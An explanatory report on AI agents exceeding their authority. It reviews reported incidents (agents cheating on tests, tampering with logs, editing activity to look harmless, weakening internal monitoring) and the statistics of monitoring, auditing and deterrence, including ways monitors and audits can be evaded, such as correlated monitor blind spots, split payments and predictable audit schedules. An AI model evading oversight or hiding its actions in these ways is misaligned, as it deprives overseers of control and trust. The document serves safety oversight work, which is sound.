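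The danger from an agent that exceeds its authority depends on its skill as well as its willingness to break the rules. Suppose two models each attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, but one succeeded in three quarters of its attempts and the other in one quarter. The first would complete attacks in 30 per cent of runs and the second in 10 per cent, even though both were equally willing to attack.

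OpenAI's own results favour Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out contrary independent findings, such as simulated attacks in which Astra created fake identities. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the results of a further set of AISI tests, which measured how often a model attempted to cheat, meaning that it took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal.

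| What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsanctioned actions on the live internet | 2.9% | Mythos 5: 20.9% | AISI |
| Runs with an attempt to cheat on a cyber test | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% | Axios |
| Going beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | Socket |

Sol's rate ranges from 2.9 to 48 per cent, depending on the test, so a single rate for a model means little without a description of the test. A laboratory choosing an agent would learn most from a test that resembled its own work, with the same tools, instructions and limits.

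### What were the agents trying to do?

Researchers and developers disagree about why these agents broke the rules. The agents may have pursued their tasks too eagerly, misunderstood what they were allowed to do, or had aims opposed to their overseers'. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score is already misaligned, since nobody intended it to pursue the score that way, but it is harder to tell whether any agent was working against its overseers.

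There is a lot of evidence that agents are over-eager. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. AISI similarly concluded that the agent in its own case deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task, without being told to.

The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation well. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their method too. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack independently and found that agents spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the answers (Greenblatt, 2026,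 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI's scoring program did not check the method, so this work gained the agents nothing.

Training may have encouraged this persistence. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models when they succeeded by unintended methods. Earlier in 2026, it noticed a related problem in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company paused access to that model, strengthened its safeguards and then restored access. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, argues that developers had trained the model not to give up, and that it therefore kept trying to get past the limits of its environment. But difficulty and persistence do not explain every violation, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

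Anthropic's three incidents are the best evidence that agents sometimes exceed their authority because they misunderstand what they are allowed to do. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The company found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. AISI's agents also had unclear instructions. OpenAI points out that AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but had not explained how they were allowed to use the internet.

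However, some agents continued after noticing the problem, so misunderstood instructions cannot fully explain their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was a real company, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. At Hugging Face, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part.

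The most worrying explanation is that the agents have aims opposed to those of their overseers, but it has the least direct support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agents could have caused this whether or not they had a hostile aim. Some of what agents did is more direct evidence about their aims. Agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs, and some gave up their own tasks to gather access and passwords for the group. One of AISI's agents edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding work, and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to The Straits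 Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

An agent that is only trying to finish its task may also hide its cheating, because its overseers would stop it if they knew. Over-eagerness and unclear or mistaken instructions are therefore enough to explain most of the record, though perhaps not all of it. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the email code it disclosed in November was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection. An incident can also be serious even when the motive is innocent. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity, calls it a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

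### What evidence would settle the question?

Asking agents is not enough to establish how often they exceed their authority. In AISI's tests of cheating, models often failed to admit afterwards that they had cheated, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Experiments that change one condition at a time would be more informative.

Suppose the enzyme agent orders from an unapproved supplier. Investigators could repeat the task many times with the rule about suppliers stated plainly. If the forbidden orders stopped, the agent had probably misunderstood its permissions. If the orders continued, investigators could make the task easier or tell the agent it may stop and report failure. If the orders then stopped, over-eagerness was probably the cause.

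The investigators could test for an opposed aim by giving the agent a chance to escape oversight when doing so would not help with its task. For example, they could let it switch off the log of its orders after the enzyme had arrived. An agent that cared only about getting the enzyme would have no reason to do this. If the agent switched off the log in run after run, and had no instruction it could have misread, that would be evidence of an aim opposed to its overseers' aims. The test would work only if the agent could not tell it was being tested.

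Futurum Group reports that Astra sometimes went out of scope in AISI's simulations despite explicit instructions. Misunderstanding therefore cannot fully explain Astra's violations, although clear instructions may still reduce them.

METR had earlier documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators should establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it tried to deceive people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should also try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the model's training.

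At present, outsiders can rarely repeat an agent's task to see what changes the result, because they usually don't know exactly which model was involved. Of the 59 incidents on Manifold's list, only 24 per cent came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12 per cent with the exact model and version.

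## How much can a monitor catch when harmful actions are rare?

A monitor can be a person, a program or another AI model. Its detection rate is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. A developer can estimate both in tests. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. The base rate is unknown for agents in ordinary use, but if it is very low, most alarms from even a good monitor will be false.

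Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, 10 of which are harmful. The company's monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful calls and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9 harmful calls and about 1,000 harmless ones. An investigator who opens a flagged call at random has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a harmful one.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

The same calculation works for any monitor. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N actions, bN are harmful, and the monitor flags dbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and the monitor flags f(1 − b)N of them. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms cancels N and gives Bayes' rule:

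share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

In the example, the probability that a call is harmful if there is an alarm is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.00099999), or about 0.9 per cent. The investigator needs this figure, but people often expect it to be closer to the detection rate of 90 per cent, which is the probability of an alarm if a call is harmful. Ignoring how rare harmful calls are when estimating it is called the base-rate fallacy.

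An alarm from this monitor is still strong evidence. Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged call is harmful = b/(1 − b) × d/f

Before an alarm, the odds that a call is harmful are 1 to 99,999. The detection rate is 900 times the false-alarm rate, so an alarm multiplies those odds by 900, to about 1 to 111. The flagged call is still probably harmless.

By the same formula, lowering the monitor's false-alarm rate would help the investigator more than catching more harmful calls. If the monitor caught all 10 harmful calls, the share of real alarms would rise only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. If its false-alarm rate fell to 0.01 per cent, the share would rise to about 8 per cent. The base rate matters just as much. If 1,000 of the million calls were harmful, the original monitor would flag 900 of them and 999 harmless ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be real.

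A call that the monitor doesn't flag is almost certainly harmless, since only about one in a million of these calls is harmful. But only one in 100,000 of all calls is harmful to begin with, so most of this reassurance comes from the low base rate. To find the harmful call that the monitor missed, the company would have to examine some of the unflagged calls.

### How few false alarms are few enough?

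Computer security specialists faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small office network with a few dozen users, which might produce a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, so 20 records in a million were signs of an attack.

Under these assumptions, even a detector that caught every attack could produce mostly false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds would be real, and the share would still be about 58 per cent at a more realistic detection rate of 70 per cent. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on such a detector is its ability to suppress false alarms.

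Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between 10 and 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. These results are more than 25 years old, so they don't show how good current monitors are. But the arithmetic has not changed, and he expected faster computers to make the problem worse because they would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks. An agent that makes thousands of harmless tool calls also adds records without adding attacks.

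Axelsson acknowledged that his assumptions were rough. He had no measured base rate, and he treated all attacks as equally hard to detect. The number of false alarms also depends on how the records are grouped. When he grouped the million records into 100,000 events of 10 records each, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 meant one false alarm a day instead of ten. A company that monitors agents can similarly choose to judge single tool calls or whole tasks. Judging whole tasks gives the monitor fewer decisions and more context, but the agent may have done the harm before the task ends.

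### Setting the alarm threshold

Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but causes more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from a monitor that flags nothing to one that flags everything. A monitor that flagged actions at random would follow a straight line between these two ends, so a useful monitor's curve lies above that line.

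The table shows three thresholds for the company's monitor. Its figures come from modeling the scores of harmless and harmful calls as two bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not fit this pattern, especially at the extremes, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Threshold | Harmful calls caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 20,400 | 0.05% |
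| Medium | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 5 | 6 | 45% |

The best threshold depends on how long a false alarm takes to check and how much harm a missed call could do. At the medium threshold, investigators check about 112 alarms for each harmful call they find. If each check takes ten minutes, checking every alarm takes 168 hours, or 21 working days. Moving to the low threshold would add about 19,400 false alarms and catch, on average, 0.9 more harmful calls, which is more than 21,000 extra checks for each extra catch. Those checks could be worthwhile if a missed call might release a dangerous organism, but not if it would only delay a laboratory's work by an afternoon.

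The best-known calculation of this kind concerns lie detectors. The United States Department of Energy was using polygraph tests, which record physical responses such as heart rate, to screen employees at its laboratories for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took such a test. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This was higher than the Council thought polygraph screening could achieve.

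| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail the test | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass the test | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass the test | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the stricter threshold for raising an alarm, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the employees correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. A procedure that passed everybody would classify 99.9 per cent correctly and catch no spies. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a monitor when harmful actions are rare.

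The Council concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen federal employees. It also worried that officials in several agencies appeared to believe that a pass cleared an employee of suspicion. In the table's right-hand column, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 0.08 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent of everyone tested. A pass therefore provides almost no information, and a laboratory that relaxed its other precautions because of one would be less protected.

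The same test can be useful where the base rate is higher. The National Research Council considered a less accurate polygraph, with an index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the people who lie. If half of the people tested are guilty, as might happen among suspects in a criminal investigation, 81 per cent of those who fail are guilty. If only one in 1,000 is guilty, the figure is 0.4 per cent. In an appendix that the National Academies Press published with the report, the Council gives the number of false alarms for each guilty person caught, again with a threshold that catches half of them:

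| Base rate | Accuracy index 0.90 | Accuracy index 0.80 | Accuracy index 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 232 | 411 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.0 | 23 | 41 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, improving the index from 0.70 to 0.90 cuts false alarms to about a sixth. Using the same test on a group in which guilt is ten times as common cuts them to about a tenth. For the same reason, a company may get more from a monitor that examines only orders, payments and permission changes than from one that examines every web search. The narrower monitor helps only if harm is more common among those tool calls, and it would miss any harm done through other calls.

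The Council also knew of no more accurate test that could follow up a failed polygraph screening. In medicine, a cheap first test can be useful despite many false alarms because doctors follow it with a more accurate one. People investigating an agent can usually check an alarm by reading the full record of the task or telephoning the supplier.

### Adding a second check

Suppose a second AI model reviews every call that the company's monitor flags, and the company investigates only the calls that both models flag. The review model has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, it confirms about 8 of the 9 real alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false ones. The investigator now has 18 alarms to check, which takes three hours instead of 168, and almost half of them are real.

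At the high threshold in the earlier table, the share of alarms that are real is nearly the same as with the review model, but the monitor catches only 5 harmful calls. The review model does better because it adds new information, while raising the threshold only applies a stricter cutoff to the same score.

The drawback is that the company now misses about 2 of the 10 harmful calls. To miss fewer, it could run both models on every call and act if either raised an alarm. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same harmful call only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the pair would catch an average of 9.9 out of 10. But the pair would also produce about 11,000 false alarms, most of them from the review model.

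These results depend heavily on independence. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers commonly assume that medical tests err independently because it simplifies the mathematics, and manufacturers typically do not report how the errors of different tests are related. The correction for two dependent tests is short. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, adds a covariance, a term for how much more often two tests give the same result than chance would predict. For two monitors with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

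share of harmful actions that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors miss exactly the same actions. The formula for false alarms is the same, with the two false-alarm rates in place of m₁ and m₂.

The correlated rows in the next table use a correlation of 0.56 for misses, which researchers measured for the errors of three leading models in a different task. The 0.1 correlation for false alarms in those rows is an assumption.

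| Arrangement | Harmful calls caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 |
| Both must flag the call, independent errors | 8.1 | 10 |
| Both must flag the call, correlated errors | 8.6 | 320 |
| Either may flag the call, independent errors | 9.9 | 11,000 |
| Either may flag the call, correlated errors | 9.4 | 10,700 |

If either model can raise the alarm, the pair misses a harmful call only when both models miss it. Shared misses raise the pair's miss rate from 1 per cent of harmful calls to 6 per cent. If both models miss exactly the same calls, the pair catches 9 out of 10, and the review model adds only false alarms.

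If both models must flag a call, shared misses slightly increase the number of catches, because the review model rejects fewer of the calls that the monitor caught. It never receives the calls that the monitor missed, so it cannot recover them. The danger in this arrangement is shared false alarms. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the number of false alarms that pass both models from 10 to about 320, because the review model confirms 32 per cent of the monitor's false alarms instead of 1 per cent. This could easily happen if both models tended to flag any order that named a toxin, including orders from a laboratory developing an antidote.

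### Why similar models make the same mistakes

Two models may have learned from much of the same text and had similar later training. If an unusual kind of harm was missing from both models' training, both may classify it as routine. Diagnostic tests have the same problem. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on evaluating such tests, notes that tests built on similar principles tend to give the same wrong results more often.

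*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models agree when both are wrong, using more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Some of the excess could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but such an answer would mislead two monitors as well.

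Models made the same errors more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A monitor bought from a second company may therefore help less than the buyer expects.

Kim and colleagues also had some models mark other models' answers. The marking models overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong. A weak monitor of a strong agent might similarly raise false alarms about good work it does not understand, although judging a tool call is very different from choosing an answer in a test.

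Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs and compared their choices with trusted labels. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

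effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, this is 3 / 2.12, so three votes from these models carry about as much statistical evidence as 1.4 independent votes. The experiment did not identify the cause of the correlation. It tested preferences between answers, so the correlation for monitors that look for harmful tool calls could be higher or lower.

Small changes to a model did little to make its errors more independent. In most of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, rewording the instructions did not remove the correlation. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Combining leading models with smaller, openly available ones worked better, with an average correlation of 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. But the small models were less accurate.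 The majority vote of a mixed group of 11 models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

A different kind of monitor may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one decision model made confidently. The data could not show whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions or something else. The human raters disagreed on some cases, so some of the apparent shared errors may reflect uncertainty about the right answer.

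A company can test its own pair of monitors by giving both the same 100 simulated harmful calls. If each misses 10 per cent and their misses are independent, about 1 call should get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, about 6 should. But a low average correlation would not rule out shared failures. When Hossain and colleagues changed the trusted labels to simulate a group of judges that failed together, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 even though the majority decisions became less reliable. The company would learn more from checking which calls both monitors missed and what those calls had in common.

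### What a test with no failures proves

A monitor might catch every harmful action in a test, or an agent might complete a test without taking any. Neither result shows that the true failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

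(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval, is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this 3/n rule to surgeons who reported more than 30 operations without complications.

The 1 per cent limit for the enzyme agent's 300 clean trial orders follows from this rule. A thousand clean tool calls would lower the limit to 0.3 per cent, which still allows 3,000 harmful calls in a million. The company would need about 300,000 clean calls to show with the same confidence that no more than 10 calls in a million are harmful.

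The rule applies to monitors as well. If a monitor catches all of 30 simulated harmful calls, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Testing for false alarms is easier because harmless calls are plentiful. If a company runs a monitor on 300,000 of them and none raises an alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably no higher than the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson wanted. Harmful calls are so rare that testers usually have to invent them, and the invented ones may be easier to detect than real ones.

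A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if investigators would miss some harmful actions. If they would notice only a share d of them, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions after n calls rises from 3/n to about 3/(dn). With 300,000 calls, the limit is about 11 in a million at a detection rate of 90 per cent and 50 in a million at 20 per cent.

The limit holds only if real use resembles the test and the agent behaves the same way in both. In a large American evaluation of intrusion detectors, which Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply when the detectors faced previously unknown kinds of attack. The test orders must also vary, because repeating one order a thousand times shows little about how an agent handles a different one.

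*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises another objection to using 3/n as an estimate, warning that cautious upper limits may distort later calculations, such as a decision between two options. For example, an agent with 300 clean trials has an upper limit of 1 per cent, while one with 3,000 has a limit of 0.1 per cent. A laboratory that treated these limits as the agents' actual failure rates would conclude that the less tested agent is ten times as dangerous, even though the agents may differ only in how much they were tested.

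The paper recommends starting from an informative prior, a probability distribution that reflects everything already known about the risk, and updating it with the trials. Distributions meant to express no prior knowledge are less helpful because different versions give different answers. After 300 clean trials, two common versions give average estimates of 0.33 per cent and 0.17 per cent for the failure rate. But reliable evidence about harmful actions by AI agents in ordinary use is so scarce that experts could reasonably start from very different informative priors. The 3/n limit avoids that disagreement if people use it only as a limit.

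## How should a limited audit budget be spent?

Auditing actions that raised no alarm can uncover harmful ones that a monitor missed. For the enzyme agent, an auditor might read the messages that led to one order and call the supplier to confirm what it sold. Because this takes time, the laboratory's staff can closely examine only a limited number of actions or records in a given period, and that number is the laboratory's audit budget.

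### Random sampling

Suppose the agent has left N records, D of them harmful, and auditors examine n records at random. Each harmful record escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᴰ. Let b be the chance of missing every harmful record that the laboratory is willing to accept. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

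The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this formula when it inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* explains that the formula approximates an exact calculation. The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 records and a 5 per cent chance of missing every harmful one.

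| Harmful records among 1,000 | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

The approximation is close to the exact answer, which is 450 audits for five harmful records. If the number of harmful records stays at five, the number of audits needed grows in proportion to the total number of records, so auditors would have to examine about 451,000 records out of a million. A thousand interviews are enough for a national opinion poll only because the poll measures views that many people hold.

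Neither the laboratory nor nuclear inspectors know D in advance, so the inspectors use the smallest number of missing items that would matter. According to the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary, 8 kilograms is roughly the amount of plutonium with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. If a store holds 1,000 containers with one kilogram of plutonium in each, a thief would have to empty at least eight to get that much, so D is 8. Inspectors would then need to measure 251 containers to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft, which the agency calls a "high" detection probability. For a "low" probability of 20 per cent, they would need to measure only 28.

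For an AI agent, the smallest number of harmful records that matters may be one, because a single order could bring a dangerous organism into the laboratory and a single message could publish a dangerous design. When D is 1, the formula reduces to n = N(1 − b), so the chance of catching the harmful record equals the share of records that auditors examine. Random sampling therefore saves auditors almost no work, and an audit after an irreversible action is too late to prevent it. The laboratory needs to check every action of this kind before it happens, or withhold the access that makes it possible.

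A thief could also take a little plutonium from each of many containers. More containers would then be missing some, but each loss would be harder to detect, so the IAEA divides its sample between rough checks for large losses and precise measurements for small ones. An agent could similarly split one unauthorised payment into fifty small ones. Auditors would be more likely to sample one of the fifty, but less likely to notice anything wrong with it.

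The formula assumes that an auditor recognises every harmful record. If five records are harmful and auditors recognise only 90 per cent of harmful records, the laboratory needs 501 audits instead of 451. If only one is harmful, even auditing all 1,000 leaves a 10 per cent chance of missing it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, a 2026 paper on the best way to allocate audits, lists noisy or partial verification among the open problems for its methods.

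### Random, risk-weighted and complete review

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 records are orders and the other 900 are literature searches, calculations and file changes. Each audit takes ten minutes, and the laboratory has time for 200. It could choose all 200 records at random, or it could weight the sample by risk, auditing every order and a random 100 of the other records. The table compares these plans with a complete review, assuming that one record is harmful and that auditors would recognise it.

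| Review | Staff time | Chance of catching a harmful order | Chance of catching another harmful record | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 hours | 20% | 20% | Four fifths of everything, including orders |
| Risk-weighted | 33 hours | 100% | 11% | Most records that staff had judged low-risk |
| Complete | 167 hours | 100% | 100% | Only actions that left no record |

If there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the harmful record is an order, the risk-weighted plan is more likely to catch it than the random plan for the same staff time. But a misaligned agent that knew the plan could do its harm in other records, where auditors would catch it only 11 per cent of the time.

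Whether this matters depends on how much harm the agent could do in other ways. Suppose a harmful order did 10 units of damage and any other harmful action did 1. An agent facing random audits would choose an order, escape detection 80 per cent of the time and cause 8 units of expected damage. Under the risk-weighted plan, it would do best to choose another action, causing 0.89 units of expected damage. It therefore makes sense to weight audits by how much damage an action could do as well as by how suspicious it looks. The laboratory should still audit some low-risk records, partly because its staff may have misjudged the risk.

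*Audit Games* (2013) analyses a similar choice for a hospital that wants to catch employees who look at patients' records without good reason. In its model, the hospital commits to an audit plan, and an employee learns the plan and then picks the best target. This follows the computer security principle that a defence should work even if the attacker knows how it operates. A laboratory can publish the share of orders it audits, as long as nobody can predict which orders it will select.

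Auditors also differ in what they can check. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to auditors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. If only one biologist in the laboratory can judge a DNA sequence, and she has time for 40 orders, the laboratory can properly audit at most 40 per cent of its orders, even if it hires more accountants.

The laboratory could also combine quick checks with thorough ones. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* shows how nuclear inspectors can combine any number of measurement methods that differ in accuracy and effort. The laboratory could spend its 33 hours on a one-minute check of all 1,000 records and a full audit of 100. If the quick check recognises half of all harmful records, the chance of catching a single harmful record among the 1,000 is 55 per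 cent (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), compared with 20 per cent for 200 full audits. The chance falls to 10 per cent if an agent has learned to make its actions pass the quick check.

Even a complete review depends on accurate records. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists ways to hide a diversion of nuclear material, including falsified records, dummy items, and material borrowed from another facility for the inspection. Inspectors therefore measure the material themselves and sometimes visit several facilities at once. Agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with logs, so an auditor should compare the agent's log with records the agent cannot alter, such as the supplier's invoices.

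### Inspection games and deterrence

Audits may also prevent harm by deterring it. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may want to break the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these models from quality control, in which nobody is trying to evade the inspector. An inspection game therefore suits an agent that times a forbidden order to avoid detection, but not one that orders the wrong item because it confused two catalogue numbers.

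Suppose that someone who breaks a rule gains g if nobody catches them and loses s if somebody does. Obeying the rule brings neither gain nor loss. If the chance of being caught is p, the expected value of breaking the rule is (1 − p)g − ps. Audits deter the violation when this is negative:

ps > (1 − p)g

p > g/(g + s)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, any chance of being caught above 10 per cent deters. For a single harmful record among 1,000, this means auditing slightly more than 100, while a 95 per cent chance of catching it would take 950. Deterrence can therefore take far fewer audits than detection. But if someone loses nothing when caught (s = 0), the condition becomes p > 1, so no chance below certainty deters them.

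The relevant p is the chance that a violation is caught, not just audited. If auditors recognise only half of the violations they examine, the laboratory has to audit more than 20 per cent of records to raise p above the same 10 per cent.

Raising the penalty s from 9 to 19 lowers the required chance to 5 per cent, which might save the laboratory money. But Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that stronger penalties discourage violations, so most audits find nothing and the auditor has less reason to audit. Suppose that finding a harmful record is worth as much to the auditor as 20 audits cost. Auditing is then worthwhile only while more than one record in 20 is harmful. If both sides respond to each other, they are in balance only when 5 per cent of records are harmful. A higher penalty lowers the number of audits at that balance but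 does not change the number of violations.

The inspector can avoid this trap by committing to an audit rate in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. The laboratory would then have to keep auditing its 10 per cent even after a year of clean results, when a manager looking for savings would be most tempted to stop.

The commitment also has to last for the whole period. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) found that when an inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. If the laboratory used up its monthly budget by the 20th and the agent could tell, nothing would deter the agent for the rest of the month. The laboratory could avoid this by auditing each order with a fixed probability, so that the agent never sees that the last audit has passed. With 30 orders a month and a 10 per cent probability, staff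 would average three audits a month and would need to do more than six in only about one month in 40.

### Would an AI agent respond to a sanction?

A person who considers fraud can lose a job, money or liberty. It is less clear what an AI agent could lose.

Penalties can change a model's behaviour during training, because developers use them to adjust the model. Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one to write code and the other to check it, while a separate program adjusted the rewards for both. The method reduced confident wrong answers on programming tests by up to 52 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, and do not assume that the model consciously reasons about rewards.

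We can infer little from this result about an agent that is already deployed. Its developers have usually finished adjusting the model, so a penalty can deter it only if it expects the penalty and has a goal the penalty would frustrate. If an agent's task is to order enzymes and ends when it places the order, the agent may lose nothing if staff discover a problem a week later. The developer could retrain or withdraw the model, but nobody knows whether a particular agent would act to avoid that. If a successful violation would let the agent escape oversight for good, nobody could penalize it afterward.

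The Hugging Face attack offers a discouraging hint. The agents expected a check on their method and tried to get past it instead of solving the tasks properly.

Since direct evidence is scarce, the cautious assumption is that s is 0 for a misaligned agent. Auditing 10 per cent of actions then gives a 10 per cent chance of catching any one harmful action but does not deter the agent. The same audits may still deter misuse, because a researcher who asks the agent for something forbidden could lose their account, salary and reputation.

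### What audits after the event can still do

An audit that comes too late to prevent one harmful action may prevent the next. If auditors catch each occurrence of a repeated fault with probability p, the fault will have occurred 1/p times on average by the time they find it. With a 20 per cent audit rate that is five times, and the chance that the fault goes undetected through ten occurrences is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). Auditing at this rate is useful against a recurring ordering mistake that costs a few hundred pounds each time, but not against an action that does catastrophic damage the first time.

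Once auditors find a fault, staff may be able to repair some of the damage and remove the cause. Anthropic could not undo the break-ins it found when it searched its old test runs, but the search allowed it to warn the victims. In the laboratory, an audit might show that the agent confuses two similar product names. Staff could then correct the catalogue and check whether their monitor would have caught the mistake. But training the agent on what auditors find, like training it on a monitor's verdicts, might teach it to hide the fault.

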